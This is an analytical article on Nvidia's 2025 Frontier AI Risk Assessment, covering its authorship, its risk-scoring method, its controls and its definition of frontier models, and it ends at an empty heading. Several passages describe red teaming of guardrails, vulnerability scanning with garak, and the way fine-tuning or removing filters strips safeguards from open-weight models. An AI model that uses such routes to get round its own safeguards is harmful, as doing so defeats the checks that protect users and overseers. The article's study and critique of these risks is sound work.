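# Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment of 2025: Authorship, Conclusions and Reception

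## What had Nvidia promised, and who wrote and approved its answer?

The *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025), by Simkin, Pope and colleagues, is Nvidia's account of how it grades the risks of its AI products and how it would treat a frontier model, which it defines as a highly capable general-purpose model that surpasses the most advanced existing ones. Nvidia is an American company known mainly for the chips other firms use to train and run AI, but it also builds models and offers them for download. It had put the document online by March 2025, within weeks of joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises dating from a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (the "Seoul commitments").

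Companies that joined promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Nvidia's framework lists four authors, but who approved it inside the company is harder to determine.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the commitments. The American ones were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The rest were Cohere, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Each promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications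 agency, the ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

The text, which survives in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I);
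- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it, and monitor how close a model comes to them (II);
- explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model (III);
- lay down the steps they will follow if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all if mitigations cannot keep the risk below that line (IV);
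- keep investing in their ability to do these things (V);
- develop and review internal governance arrangements, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI);
- tell the public how they are carrying out the promises, unless disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII);
- explain how, if at all, governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII).

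Paragraph II is the most demanding. A company should explain how it set its thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would find intolerable, and it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. The promise to stop in Paragraph IV depends on these thresholds, because it never takes effect if a company hasn't set any.

The text contains no penalty for a signatory that falls short. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary promises were enough and was told that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". At the previous summit, at Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, but Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

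The promises also cover only frontier AI, which AGORA's copy defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company with no such model can sign and publish a framework but have nothing yet to apply it to. This matters for Nvidia because Simkin and colleagues state in their abstract that the company had no frontier models under development. However, they define frontier models more narrowly than the Seoul commitments do, leaving out models that only match the most advanced ones.

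### Nvidia's late signature

Nvidia was not among the first sixteen companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The change log on the UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has an entry for 7 February 2025 about "additional organisations" but does not name them. That same day, MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit began three days later.

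The four had little in common. Magic, in California, was trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. MiniMax and 01.AI were Chinese developers of language models. MLex treated their arrival as the main news, because only one of the original sixteen, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. MLex described Nvidia as mainly a hardware developer and compared its position on the list to Samsung's.

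Why Nvidia joined is unclear. The MLex report contains no comment from the company, and the British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions. The document by Simkin and colleagues never mentions the Seoul commitments. The evidence connecting it to them is its timing, its subject and how outside organisations have catalogued it.

One of those organisations is METR, a research group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models and that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists Nvidia and Magic among the companies that have published a policy. It lists MiniMax and 01.AI among six signatories that had not, along with Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Nvidia therefore did better on the narrow promise to publish something than several companies that had had nine months'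 notice.

### Publication date and versions

The best evidence for the publication date is the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists Nvidia's document among twelve published policies and links to the web address where the current copy is hosted. Nvidia had therefore published the document by March, but the exact day is unknown, so it is unclear whether Nvidia met the 10 February deadline.

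The current copy is marked "Applicable from August 2025", which cannot be the date of first publication. It may mark a revised edition, or it may be when Nvidia meant to start applying a text that was already public. Simkin and colleagues do not explain it, and their document has no version number or list of changes.

One hint that Nvidia revised its policy comes from METR, which checks each company's policy for nine common elements. In March 2025 METR credited Nvidia with three: security for model weights, deployment safeguards and a plan for updating the policy. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits Nvidia with two more, conditions for halting development and accountability measures, and quotes a sentence about pausing development from the policy's governance chapter. Nvidia may have changed the wording, or METR may have read the old wording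 more generously. Between the two editions METR also added Cohere to its list for deployment safeguards and Meta to its list for the timing of evaluations, though its index shows no revision of either company's policy.

Other signs suggest that the text hardly changed. METR's index has a "Last updated" field for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not for Nvidia's. The newest dated works in Nvidia's footnotes are from 2024. They include the 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements*, which METR replaced in March 2025. A thorough revision that summer would probably have cited the newer edition. Nvidia most likely changed little beyond the date line, but this cannot be confirmed without an earlier copy to compare.

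The point has some weight because the Seoul signatories agreed to announce changes to their approach publicly and give reasons. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia will regularly review and update its framework. If the August version differed in substance, Nvidia should have explained why, but the document contains no such explanation.

### The four authors

The title page lists Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien, without job titles.

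Pope's role is the clearest. Nvidia's author page, *Nikki Pope*, describes Pope as the head of AI and Legal Ethics, who helps business units and product teams build the company's Trustworthy AI principles into its models and systems. Those principles matter to the document because Nvidia's method measures harm against them. Pope has a law degree and another degree in intellectual property law.

Simkin leads Nvidia's dealings with regulatory bodies and trade associations on AI and automated driving, according to ITU's speaker profile, *Barnaby Simkin*. Much of that work concerns vehicle rules and test protocols at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, the EU and the car-safety programme Euro NCAP. Simkin also coordinates the material that Nvidia's automotive customers need to get automated driving systems approved for sale. Some of this background is visible in the assessment. It uses "operational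 design domains", a term familiar from automated driving, for the conditions in which a product should work, and one of its examples is the perception module of an automated vehicle.

Neither profile is dated, so Pope and Simkin may have held slightly different posts in early 2025. Without even an undated profile for Derczynski or Parisien, their positions at Nvidia remain unconfirmed. *SafeSteer*, a paper on steering language models towards safe behaviour, lists a C. Parisien among its four authors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the paper, but the reference entry gives no affiliation, so it is unclear whether this is the same person.

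### The team of 2026

It is also unclear who has led work on the framework since. In late July 2026 Nvidia was advertising posts in a newly assembled AI Safety & Security Engineering team, a possible successor. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team*, drawing on a Business Insider report, lists a distinguished engineer as "founding technical leader", a senior manager, a security research engineer and an evaluation engineer, but names nobody in these posts. Nvidia did not answer Business Insider's request for comment, so the adverts are the main evidence of what the team is for.

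The job listings describe a software-security team. According to NVIDIA's *Distinguished Engineer, AI Safety and Security Engineering*, the team builds AI tools that find, validate and patch software vulnerabilities. The new technical leader would set the architecture and engineering standards for those tools. A companion listing, NVIDIA's *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Engineering*, is for someone to build and lead the team "from its very first engineers". The Next Web reports that the team would also vet AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) before deployment. It also reports that the listings appeared just before Nvidia helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies working on similar open-source security tools.

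The advert for the technical leader promises influence over how Nvidia "designs, tests, and validates its safety-critical AI systems", which could overlap with the 2025 framework. But the advert does not mention the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, and there is no sign that Nvidia has given the team responsibility for it.

### The governance chapter

The document ends with a two-paragraph chapter on governance. In it, Simkin and colleagues argue that rigid, uniform frameworks are impractical for a company with so many kinds of model in so many industries. They write that Nvidia has instead adopted an approach "centered on oversight and adaptive risk management".

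Its most substantial element is a set of separate risk-management teams with, in the authors' words, "the authority and expertise to intervene" in development timelines, launch decisions and strategic planning. If the teams work as described, they are a real check, because people outside a product group could delay its launch. However, the authors do not identify the teams, explain whom they report to, or give an example of an intervention. A footnote cites a 2024 report on risk governance at frontier AI companies by an outside body, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The citation may show where the idea came from, but it is not evidence that Nvidia has put it into practice.

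According to Simkin and colleagues, Nvidia also reviews models and interviews its engineers to learn things that test scores can miss, such as developers' intuitions about a model or early signs of trouble. Regular communication with employees is then supposed to keep "the correct stakeholders" informed, though the authors do not say who those are.

The chapter mentions stopping work only once, in a phrase about early detection of risks "coupled with mechanisms to pause development when necessary". The chapter does not define when a pause becomes necessary, who would order it or what would have to change before work resumed. This falls well short of Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which calls for explicit processes tied to thresholds set in advance. METR counted the phrase as a condition for halting development in December 2025, which looks lenient.

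The governance chapter describes what Nvidia has adopted, what its structures involve and what it "can create", but contains no sentence in the form "we will". Nvidia does make promises in that form elsewhere. For example, it promises to restrict access to a model's weights to essential staff at first if the model shows frontier capabilities before deployment. The governance chapter is better read as Nvidia's own description of its practice, without outside confirmation.

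It also fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments. Simkin and colleagues write that internal structures "clearly define roles and responsibilities", and under paragraph VI signatories commit to assigning roles but need not publish an organisation chart. Under paragraph VII, though, they commit to public transparency about how they are carrying out that promise, and readers of the chapter learn only that the roles exist. Paragraph VIII covers explaining how outsiders take part, and the chapter mentions none.

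### Who approved the document

The document does not identify an executive owner, a signatory or a board committee. It describes approvals only for products. A committee must approve those in the highest risk category, and a business unit leader must approve those in the next highest. The document has no equivalent rule for the framework itself or for amendments to it.

The authors give "NVIDIA's AI ethics committee" as an example of such a committee and call it independent, without specifying of whom. They do not name its members or chair, or explain whether it answers to the board. Pope's job would make a seat on it plausible, but the Nvidia profile does not mention the committee, and neither the profile nor the 2026 adverts and press coverage shows who sits on it or who approved the assessment. Somebody presumably approved it, since Nvidia hosts the document on its own site under its own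 name, and the company may have recorded the approval somewhere less visible.

Companies in this field often don't name the people responsible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that only one of twelve companies, Anthropic, documented a post resembling an executive risk officer. Some frameworks do identify a decision-maker. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI gives the final decision on deployment to its chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and Anthropic requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim safeguards. Nvidia's document identifies no comparable decision-maker, so readers cannot tell whom to ask whether a pause was considered or why one was refused.

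## How does Nvidia's method grade and reduce risk?

Nvidia's method has two steps. At the design stage, a Preliminary Risk Assessment (PRA) puts a product into one of five risk categories, which determine who must approve it. A Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA) then scores individual hazards, the specific ways the product could cause harm, and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have added controls. Simkin and colleagues argue that this existing method could also handle a frontier model.

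### The Preliminary Risk Assessment

The PRA grades a product from 1 to 5 on three criteria: its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. The highest of the three grades becomes the model risk (MR) score. These are the main entries for each grade, with what the resulting score requires:

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
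| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, recommendation, translation | Model that only responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image or speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document controls and test results, with periodic review |
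| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Completed DRA and approval by the business unit leader |
| MR5 | No entry | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Completed DRA and approval by an independent committee, such as the AI ethics committee |

An object-detection model that monitors stock in a shop is rated MR1. A similar model that detects surgical instruments is rated MR3, because healthcare is a grade 3 use.

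Oversight increases most between MR3 and MR4. At MR3, which covers healthcare and transport, the framework requires documentation and periodic review but no approval before release, though regulators may require their own.

Simkin and colleagues give the example of a product that moves from transport to defence. Its score rises from MR3 to MR4, even if the software is exactly the same, and the business unit leader must then approve the new version before release.

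Autonomy can have a larger effect. A camera system that monitors people entering a shop has grade 1 for both use and capabilities. The authors note that it would be riskier as a fully autonomous agent, but they don't score that version. Under their table, an agent that needs no user approval is grade 5, so the autonomous camera would be MR5, the same level as a frontier model. A military biometric identification system that acts autonomously under human oversight has grade 4 on all three criteria and is MR4, one level below the autonomous shop camera.

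Overrating a camera errs on the side of caution, but it means that an MR5 score is a poor guide to how much harm a product could do, and that Nvidia can have MR5 products without having a frontier model. "Many undefined capabilities" could describe most general-purpose chatbots, including ones well behind the best. Nvidia offers no test for telling undefined capabilities from the "distinct" capabilities of MR4, although the difference decides whether a committee has to approve the product.

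A common alternative is a compute threshold, which sorts models by the amount of computation used to train them. Simkin and colleagues concede that their simplified categories have "known challenges around reliability" but believe that the three criteria are a better proxy for risk than compute. They present no evidence for this, but their examples show the reasoning, since the shop model and the surgical model could have taken the same computation to train. But a company can measure computation, while two teams at Nvidia could easily disagree about whether a model's capabilities are distinct or undefined.

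### Lowering an MR score

Ordinary safety measures do not lower an MR score. The perception module of an automated vehicle, for example, stays at MR3 even with perfect perception and backup systems. This rule is sensible because it prevents a team from escaping scrutiny by pointing to its own safeguards.

Technical limits on use are an exception. A team can lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under well-defined operating conditions and then using technical controls to prevent its use outside them. Approval then passes from the independent committee to the business unit leader, who may have a commercial interest in the release. Simkin and colleagues do not explain who decides whether the restriction is strong enough.

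The exception is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia can record use, cap the number of requests and filter inputs and outputs on its own servers, but it loses that control once a model is on someone else's computer. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off external filters, remove built-in safeguards through further training (fine-tuning), and share copies that the developer cannot monitor.

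Applied strictly, Nvidia's rule should keep an open-weight model with undefined capabilities at MR5. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once a model can be downloaded, but they do not discuss how this affects the model's MR score.

Nvidia has also used licences to limit what people do with its models. Users who disable a safety guardrail without putting a substantially similar one in its place automatically lose their rights under Nvidia's Open Model License. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, reproduces this clause in full. The clause may deter a company that worries about lawsuits, but the model will still run, so the clause isn't the technical restriction that the framework requires. Nvidia doesn't use this licence for every model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), the catalogue page for a language model released in August 2026,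 lists OpenMDW instead.

### The Detailed Risk Assessment

In a DRA, a team describes the product and the conditions in which it should work, identifies hazards, scores each one, applies controls and evaluates the remaining risk. The team repeats the assessment if, for instance, it significantly modifies a component or a hazard occurs with high severity. The team stores the results in the product's model card, a standard document describing a model and its limitations.

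The score for each hazard comes from this formula:

**risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

Each part has a small set of possible values:

| Part | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
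| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Higher values are always worse, so a high value for detectability means the hazard is hard to detect. Scores range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 for the mildest possible hazard to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64 for the worst.

Simkin and colleagues do not define the four probabilities in numbers, so teams could score the same hazard differently. Small disagreements can matter because frequency multiplies everything else, and moving from "very low" to "low" doubles the total. They accept that an individual score "does not provide much insight" and want engineers to use the scores to compare models and types of harm, and to weigh the trade-offs between them.

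### The disinformation example

The document includes a template for a model that could spread disinformation in response to adversarial prompts, which are designed to make it misbehave. The hazard starts with a score of 49. The team then applies a filter that blocks toxic prompts, a limit on the rate of requests, and an invisible watermark that makes the model's output easier to identify. These controls lower the score to a residual risk of 5.

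However, the published values cannot produce a score of 49. The nearest possible result is 48, and the next one up is 64. The 49 may be a placeholder or a leftover from an earlier scale. One set of values that comes close is:

- **Before controls:** 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48
- **After controls:** 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5

Here the filter reduces the frequency from high to very low, the rate limit changes the onset from instantaneous to gradual, and the watermark changes the fault from latent to merely hard to detect. None of the three controls affects duration or predictability.

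The reduction depends mostly on the filter. Without it, the other two controls would lower the score only to 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. Under the published values, the three controls can bring a score of 48 down to 5 only if the filter cuts the frequency from 4 to 1. That is a lot to expect of a filter when people are trying to get around it, and *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* includes no test results to support it. The table is only a template, but it makes a large reduction look easy.

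The example also depends on Nvidia or a customer keeping the controls in place. Someone running a downloaded copy could leave out the filter and the rate limit. If only the watermark remained, the score would go back up to 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

It is also unclear whether 5 is low enough. Simkin and colleagues write that the MR score is correlated with "the maximum permissible harm", but they never state that maximum, so they set no risk tolerance (the greatest risk the company will accept). A team can use the DRA to show that its controls have reduced a risk, but the published method has no score above which the team must hold a product back.

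### What "severity" measures

Frontier AI Risk Assessment defines "severity" as the sum of duration and speed of onset. The formula leaves out how many people a hazard harms and how badly, which the word would ordinarily cover.

A hypothetical photo app often alters the colours in saved pictures. The change is instant and permanent, but so slight that few users notice. If the fault affects all pictures uniformly, it scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32. A second hypothetical case is a model with a very low probability of helping someone build a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. The deaths would be permanent, the project would develop gradually, and the misuse would be hard to detect and occur at random, so this hazard would score 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 2) = 7.5.

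Choosing harsher values for the weapon would not reverse the order, because any hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, half the photo app's score, however many people it would kill. This is a serious weakness in a method for assessing frontier models, whose worst hazards may be unlikely but catastrophic. Nvidia's point that only relative scores matter doesn't solve the problem, because the relative scores are wrong here.

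The PRA makes up for some of this. Its grades for intended use partly reflect the stakes, with healthcare above retail and defence above both, and a high MR score brings closer oversight. But the DRA formula does not include the MR score, so a team that used it to prioritise hazards would still start with the photo app.

### Hazards of frontier models

For products with a known use, teams can consult a repository of hazards that Nvidia compiled from incident databases, market data and consultations. Simkin and colleagues recognise that this is not enough for frontier models, which may pose risks that nobody has yet observed. They promise to stress-test such models against "extreme but plausible scenarios" and name four hazards in particular:

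- cyber offence, such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including help with developing weapons of mass destruction;
- persuasion and manipulation, such as influence operations and disinformation;
- at-scale discrimination, meaning bias and unlawful discrimination by AI systems.

Frontier AI Risk Assessment describes each hazard in only one line. It does not work through a scenario for any of them or specify how capable a model would have to be before the hazard became serious. Disinformation is the only hazard that appears in a scored example.

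### Controls

Nvidia's engineering teams choose the controls that suit their products, with more oversight at higher MR levels. Nvidia does not require particular controls for particular hazards because Simkin and colleagues consider this infeasible across so many kinds of model. A product may therefore use only some of the tools in the document.

The most prominent tool is NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source software for adding checks to a language model. Some checks reject or rewrite a user's prompt before the model receives it, while others block or edit the answer. Checks can also apply to documents the model retrieves and outside tools it uses. The original paper, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), presents these checks as a supplement to the safeguards that developers train into a model, and advises thorough testing before anyone relies on them.

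Simkin and colleagues describe Nvidia's use of such checks in one system, Cosmos, which generates video. Cosmos filters prompts with a keyword blocklist and a safety classifier, then screens the resulting video and blurs faces. Simkin and colleagues also value being able to update guardrails as new threats appear, but this is less of an advantage for people who run a model themselves, because they have to install the updates. NVIDIA's *What are the benefits and downsides of open models* (2026) lists vendor-run updates among the things users of open models give up.

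Controls built into the model are more useful for open-weight releases because they remain in the downloaded copy. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia filters its training data to remove material that could make misuse more likely, such as known images of child sexual abuse. Developers can also train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with an Nvidia model. On Scale's own benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts, further training cut the model's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3. But the training also raised its score for refusing harmless requests from 8.0% to 12.5%. However, Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model.

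Watermarks are further from being standard practice. Simkin and colleagues write that open-source tools for invisible watermarks "may be used" with Nvidia's models. They encourage other developers to add visible watermarks but say Nvidia has not added them to its foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on.

### Tests before release

The existing testing practice that Nvidia describes most clearly is its use of garak, an open-source scanner that checks language models for weaknesses. According to *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the scanner works much like a tool for probing computer networks. Components called probes send prompts to a model, and detectors analyse the answers for signs of failure. This lets a team try many known attacks quickly and repeat them whenever the model changes. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia uses garak as a "highest-priority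 assessment of models before release", but they do not specify what result would delay a release.

A scan has limits even when a model does well on it. NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* (2026) recommends that an audit also cover any available training data, the sources the model retrieves information from, guardrails and deployment controls.

Red teaming can find problems that automated tests miss. Human experts try to make the model produce harmful or forbidden output, and they attack each guardrail separately to find weak points. According to Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment, the company uses red teaming alongside benchmarks, but the paper does not report how many people take part, how long they spend or whether any come from outside the company.

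Among the public benchmarks listed in Frontier AI Risk Assessment, TruthfulQA and FEVER test for false or misleading content, and BBQ and BOLD test for biased language. None of the four directly measures whether a model can persuade people. WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge. For some other dangers, the paper only suggests adapting existing tests. MBPP measures ordinary programming ability and would need changes to detect malicious code, while MoleculeNet "could be repurposed" to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds. The paper acknowledges that few public benchmarks target frontier risks, and it sets no pass mark for those it lists.

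In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published a white paper with a shared list of risks from open-weight models, along with evaluations and controls (announced in Scovetta, 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*). On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a framework for assessing and addressing model risk. Both are for businesses that deploy models, whereas the 2025 document concerns Nvidia's own products.

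### Restricting and withdrawing a model

Simkin and colleagues promise to "initially restrict" access to the weights of a model with frontier capabilities, to apply rigorous security, and to take measures to stop customers from freely fine-tuning such a model without safeguards in NeMo Customizer, Nvidia's fine-tuning service. These are among the firmest commitments in the document. But they don't specify when the initial restriction would end, or what would have to happen before Nvidia could give more people access or publish the weights.

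Many other measures appear only as options. Nvidia can check the identity of heavy users, release a model to a small audience first, return to an earlier version or warn other developers about a hazard. It is less clear whether safety drills are also optional. The authors write that by practising for emergencies Nvidia "is able to improve their readiness", which could describe either existing drills or possible ones. Other companies also avoid firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development.

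The last resort is to remove a model from the market or delete it, which the authors write "can be considered" to prevent further misuse. This could work for a model that runs only on Nvidia's servers. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which in April 2025 replaced a faulty update to its GPT-4o model with the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

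## What did the document conclude about Nvidia's own models, and does that still hold?

Simkin and colleagues write in the document's abstract that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA", but that the company could use its existing process to spot emerging capabilities in its advanced models and choose suitable controls. The copy Nvidia hosts still includes that sentence, although the company has since released a new generation of language models and started work on another.

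The *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* does not assess any particular model. It gives no test results, MR score or residual risk for any named Nvidia product, and its passage on Cosmos covers only that system's filters. Results are supposed to go in each product's model card. For the cards, Simkin and colleagues suggest assessing models at 95–99% confidence, compared with 50% for quick checks during development.

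Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment gives no evidence for its conclusion about Nvidia's own models. It doesn't compare them with anyone else's or identify the models it treats as the most advanced.

### What counts as a frontier model

Simkin and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier only if it "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". The Seoul definition, in AGORA's copy, is worded almost the same but includes models that "match or exceed" those capabilities.

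Because of the missing word, Nvidia's definition excludes any developer that matches the leading models without surpassing them. If three companies had equally capable models at the top of the field, all three would have frontier models under the Seoul definition, but none would under Nvidia's, because no model would exceed the other two.

Read literally, Nvidia's definition is even narrower, because only an unreleased model could meet it. Once a record-breaking model is released, it is one of the most advanced models in existence, and it cannot exceed itself. Nvidia probably didn't intend this, since the document also discusses taking frontier models off the market.

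The definition also fits badly with the PRA. In one passage Simkin and colleagues write "MR5 (frontier models)", as if the two were the same, although a model's MR5 score does not depend on how it compares with its rivals. The definition and this passage are compatible if every frontier model is MR5 but some MR5 models are not frontier models.

A model rated MR5 needs committee approval, but Nvidia's promises on stress tests, access to weights and fine-tuning apply to frontier models. If Nvidia rates a model MR5 but does not consider it frontier, those promises may not apply.

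### Nvidia's models since 2024

The claim was easy to believe in early 2025. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the company's Nemotron language models, the main Nemotron line was then adapted from Meta's Llama models. In August 2025, the month the document is dated, Nvidia released a Nemotron model it had trained from scratch, but that model had only 9 billion parameters.

The larger Nemotron 3 models followed in 2026. They use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of a model's parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the usual estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The figures for Super and Ultra come from Nvidia's technical reports, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and those for Super VL come from Dotson's *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for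 agentic systems* (2026).

| Model | Release | Parameters (total / active) | Training tokens | Estimated compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion / all | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion / 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion / 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
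| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 billion / 12 billion (assumed) | 26 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

The estimates cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They leave out most of the later work, such as reinforcement learning.

### How close Ultra came to the frontier

Nvidia's marketing makes Ultra sound like a frontier model. The white paper that announced the family, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), promised "state-of-the-art accuracy and reasoning performance". NVIDIA (2026) calls Ultra "frontier-scale" in its model card.

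The comparisons in the technical report are more modest. Nvidia compared Ultra with three Chinese models that anyone can download (GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5) and found similar accuracy. Ultra was clearly faster, producing between 1.6 and 5.9 times as much output as those models in the same time. DeepLearning.AI also praises Ultra's speed in its article *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* but judges its performance "not in the top tier".

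Nvidia doesn't really dispute this. In its overview, the company describes the argument for Nemotron as "economic rather than a claim to top a leaderboard". Agents make thousands of routine calls to a model, so a cheap, fast model can be more useful than the most capable one.

On this evidence, the conclusion holds for Ultra, and it would also hold under the Seoul definition, because a model outside the top tier neither matches nor exceeds the best models. However, neither definition specifies which abilities count, and a model could match the best at one task while trailing at most others.

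The stronger objection is that the definition compares a model with its rivals, while the harm a model could do depends on its own abilities. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, the best model scored 8%. Ultra scored 26.7% without tools, according to its model card. By that measure, Ultra would have been far ahead of the frontier in January 2025, two months before Nvidia's document was online. It wasn't a frontier model in June 2026, because other models had improved even more. If its ability to help with a cyberattack had grown in the same way, that help would be just as dangerous even if a rival could offer more.

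Nvidia could reply that a release adds little risk when better models are already available. This argument is weaker when the better models are closed, because their developers can monitor users and cut them off. But it has some force for Ultra, since people could already download Chinese models of similar accuracy. Nvidia would still have to support the argument with tests of dangerous capabilities, for which a general ranking of models is a poor substitute.

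### Training compute and the law

California and the EU both use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, so Nvidia's position can be tested without relying on the company's own definition.

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers that train, or start to train, such a model, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's guide. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and update it every year, according to ZwillGen (2025), another law firm.

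Nvidia easily passes the revenue test in California's SB 53, but Ultra's pretraining used only about a fifteenth of the compute needed to meet the law's other threshold. To reach it, Nvidia would have had to use fourteen times as much compute on later training as on pretraining, which is very unlikely. Unless it has trained something much larger without announcing it, Nvidia appears to have no duty to publish a framework under the law. Its published framework, the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, is voluntary and does not mention SB 53.

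The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Ultra's pretraining comes to about two-thirds of the EU threshold.

However, the EU also counts later training and the generation of synthetic data, and Nvidia did a lot of both. For example, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes more than ten specialised "teacher" models, whose skills Nvidia transferred to Ultra. If the additional work that counts used half as much compute as pretraining, Ultra would be roughly at the threshold.

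Nemotron-4 340B was well over the threshold above which the EU would presume that a model poses systemic risk, and Nvidia had built it about nine months before its document was online. The model came out before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Act gives developers of such older models until August 2027 to comply.

This older model, Nemotron-4 340B, also supports Simkin and colleagues' claim, made without evidence, that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Ultra used about a third as much pretraining compute, yet Nvidia calls Ultra its most capable model so far. Four months later, according to Dotson, Nvidia described Super VL as comparable to its largest reasoning models at a fifth of the size. Under a compute threshold, Nemotron-4 340B would count as the most dangerous of the three, even though it is the least capable.

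Nvidia seems to follow some of the EU's basic rules. It has published a summary of the training content for a small Nemotron model, as the AI Act requires, and lists its German subsidiary as its authorised representative.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. Nvidia was not on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear whether the company has signed since.

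### Safety information in Ultra's model card

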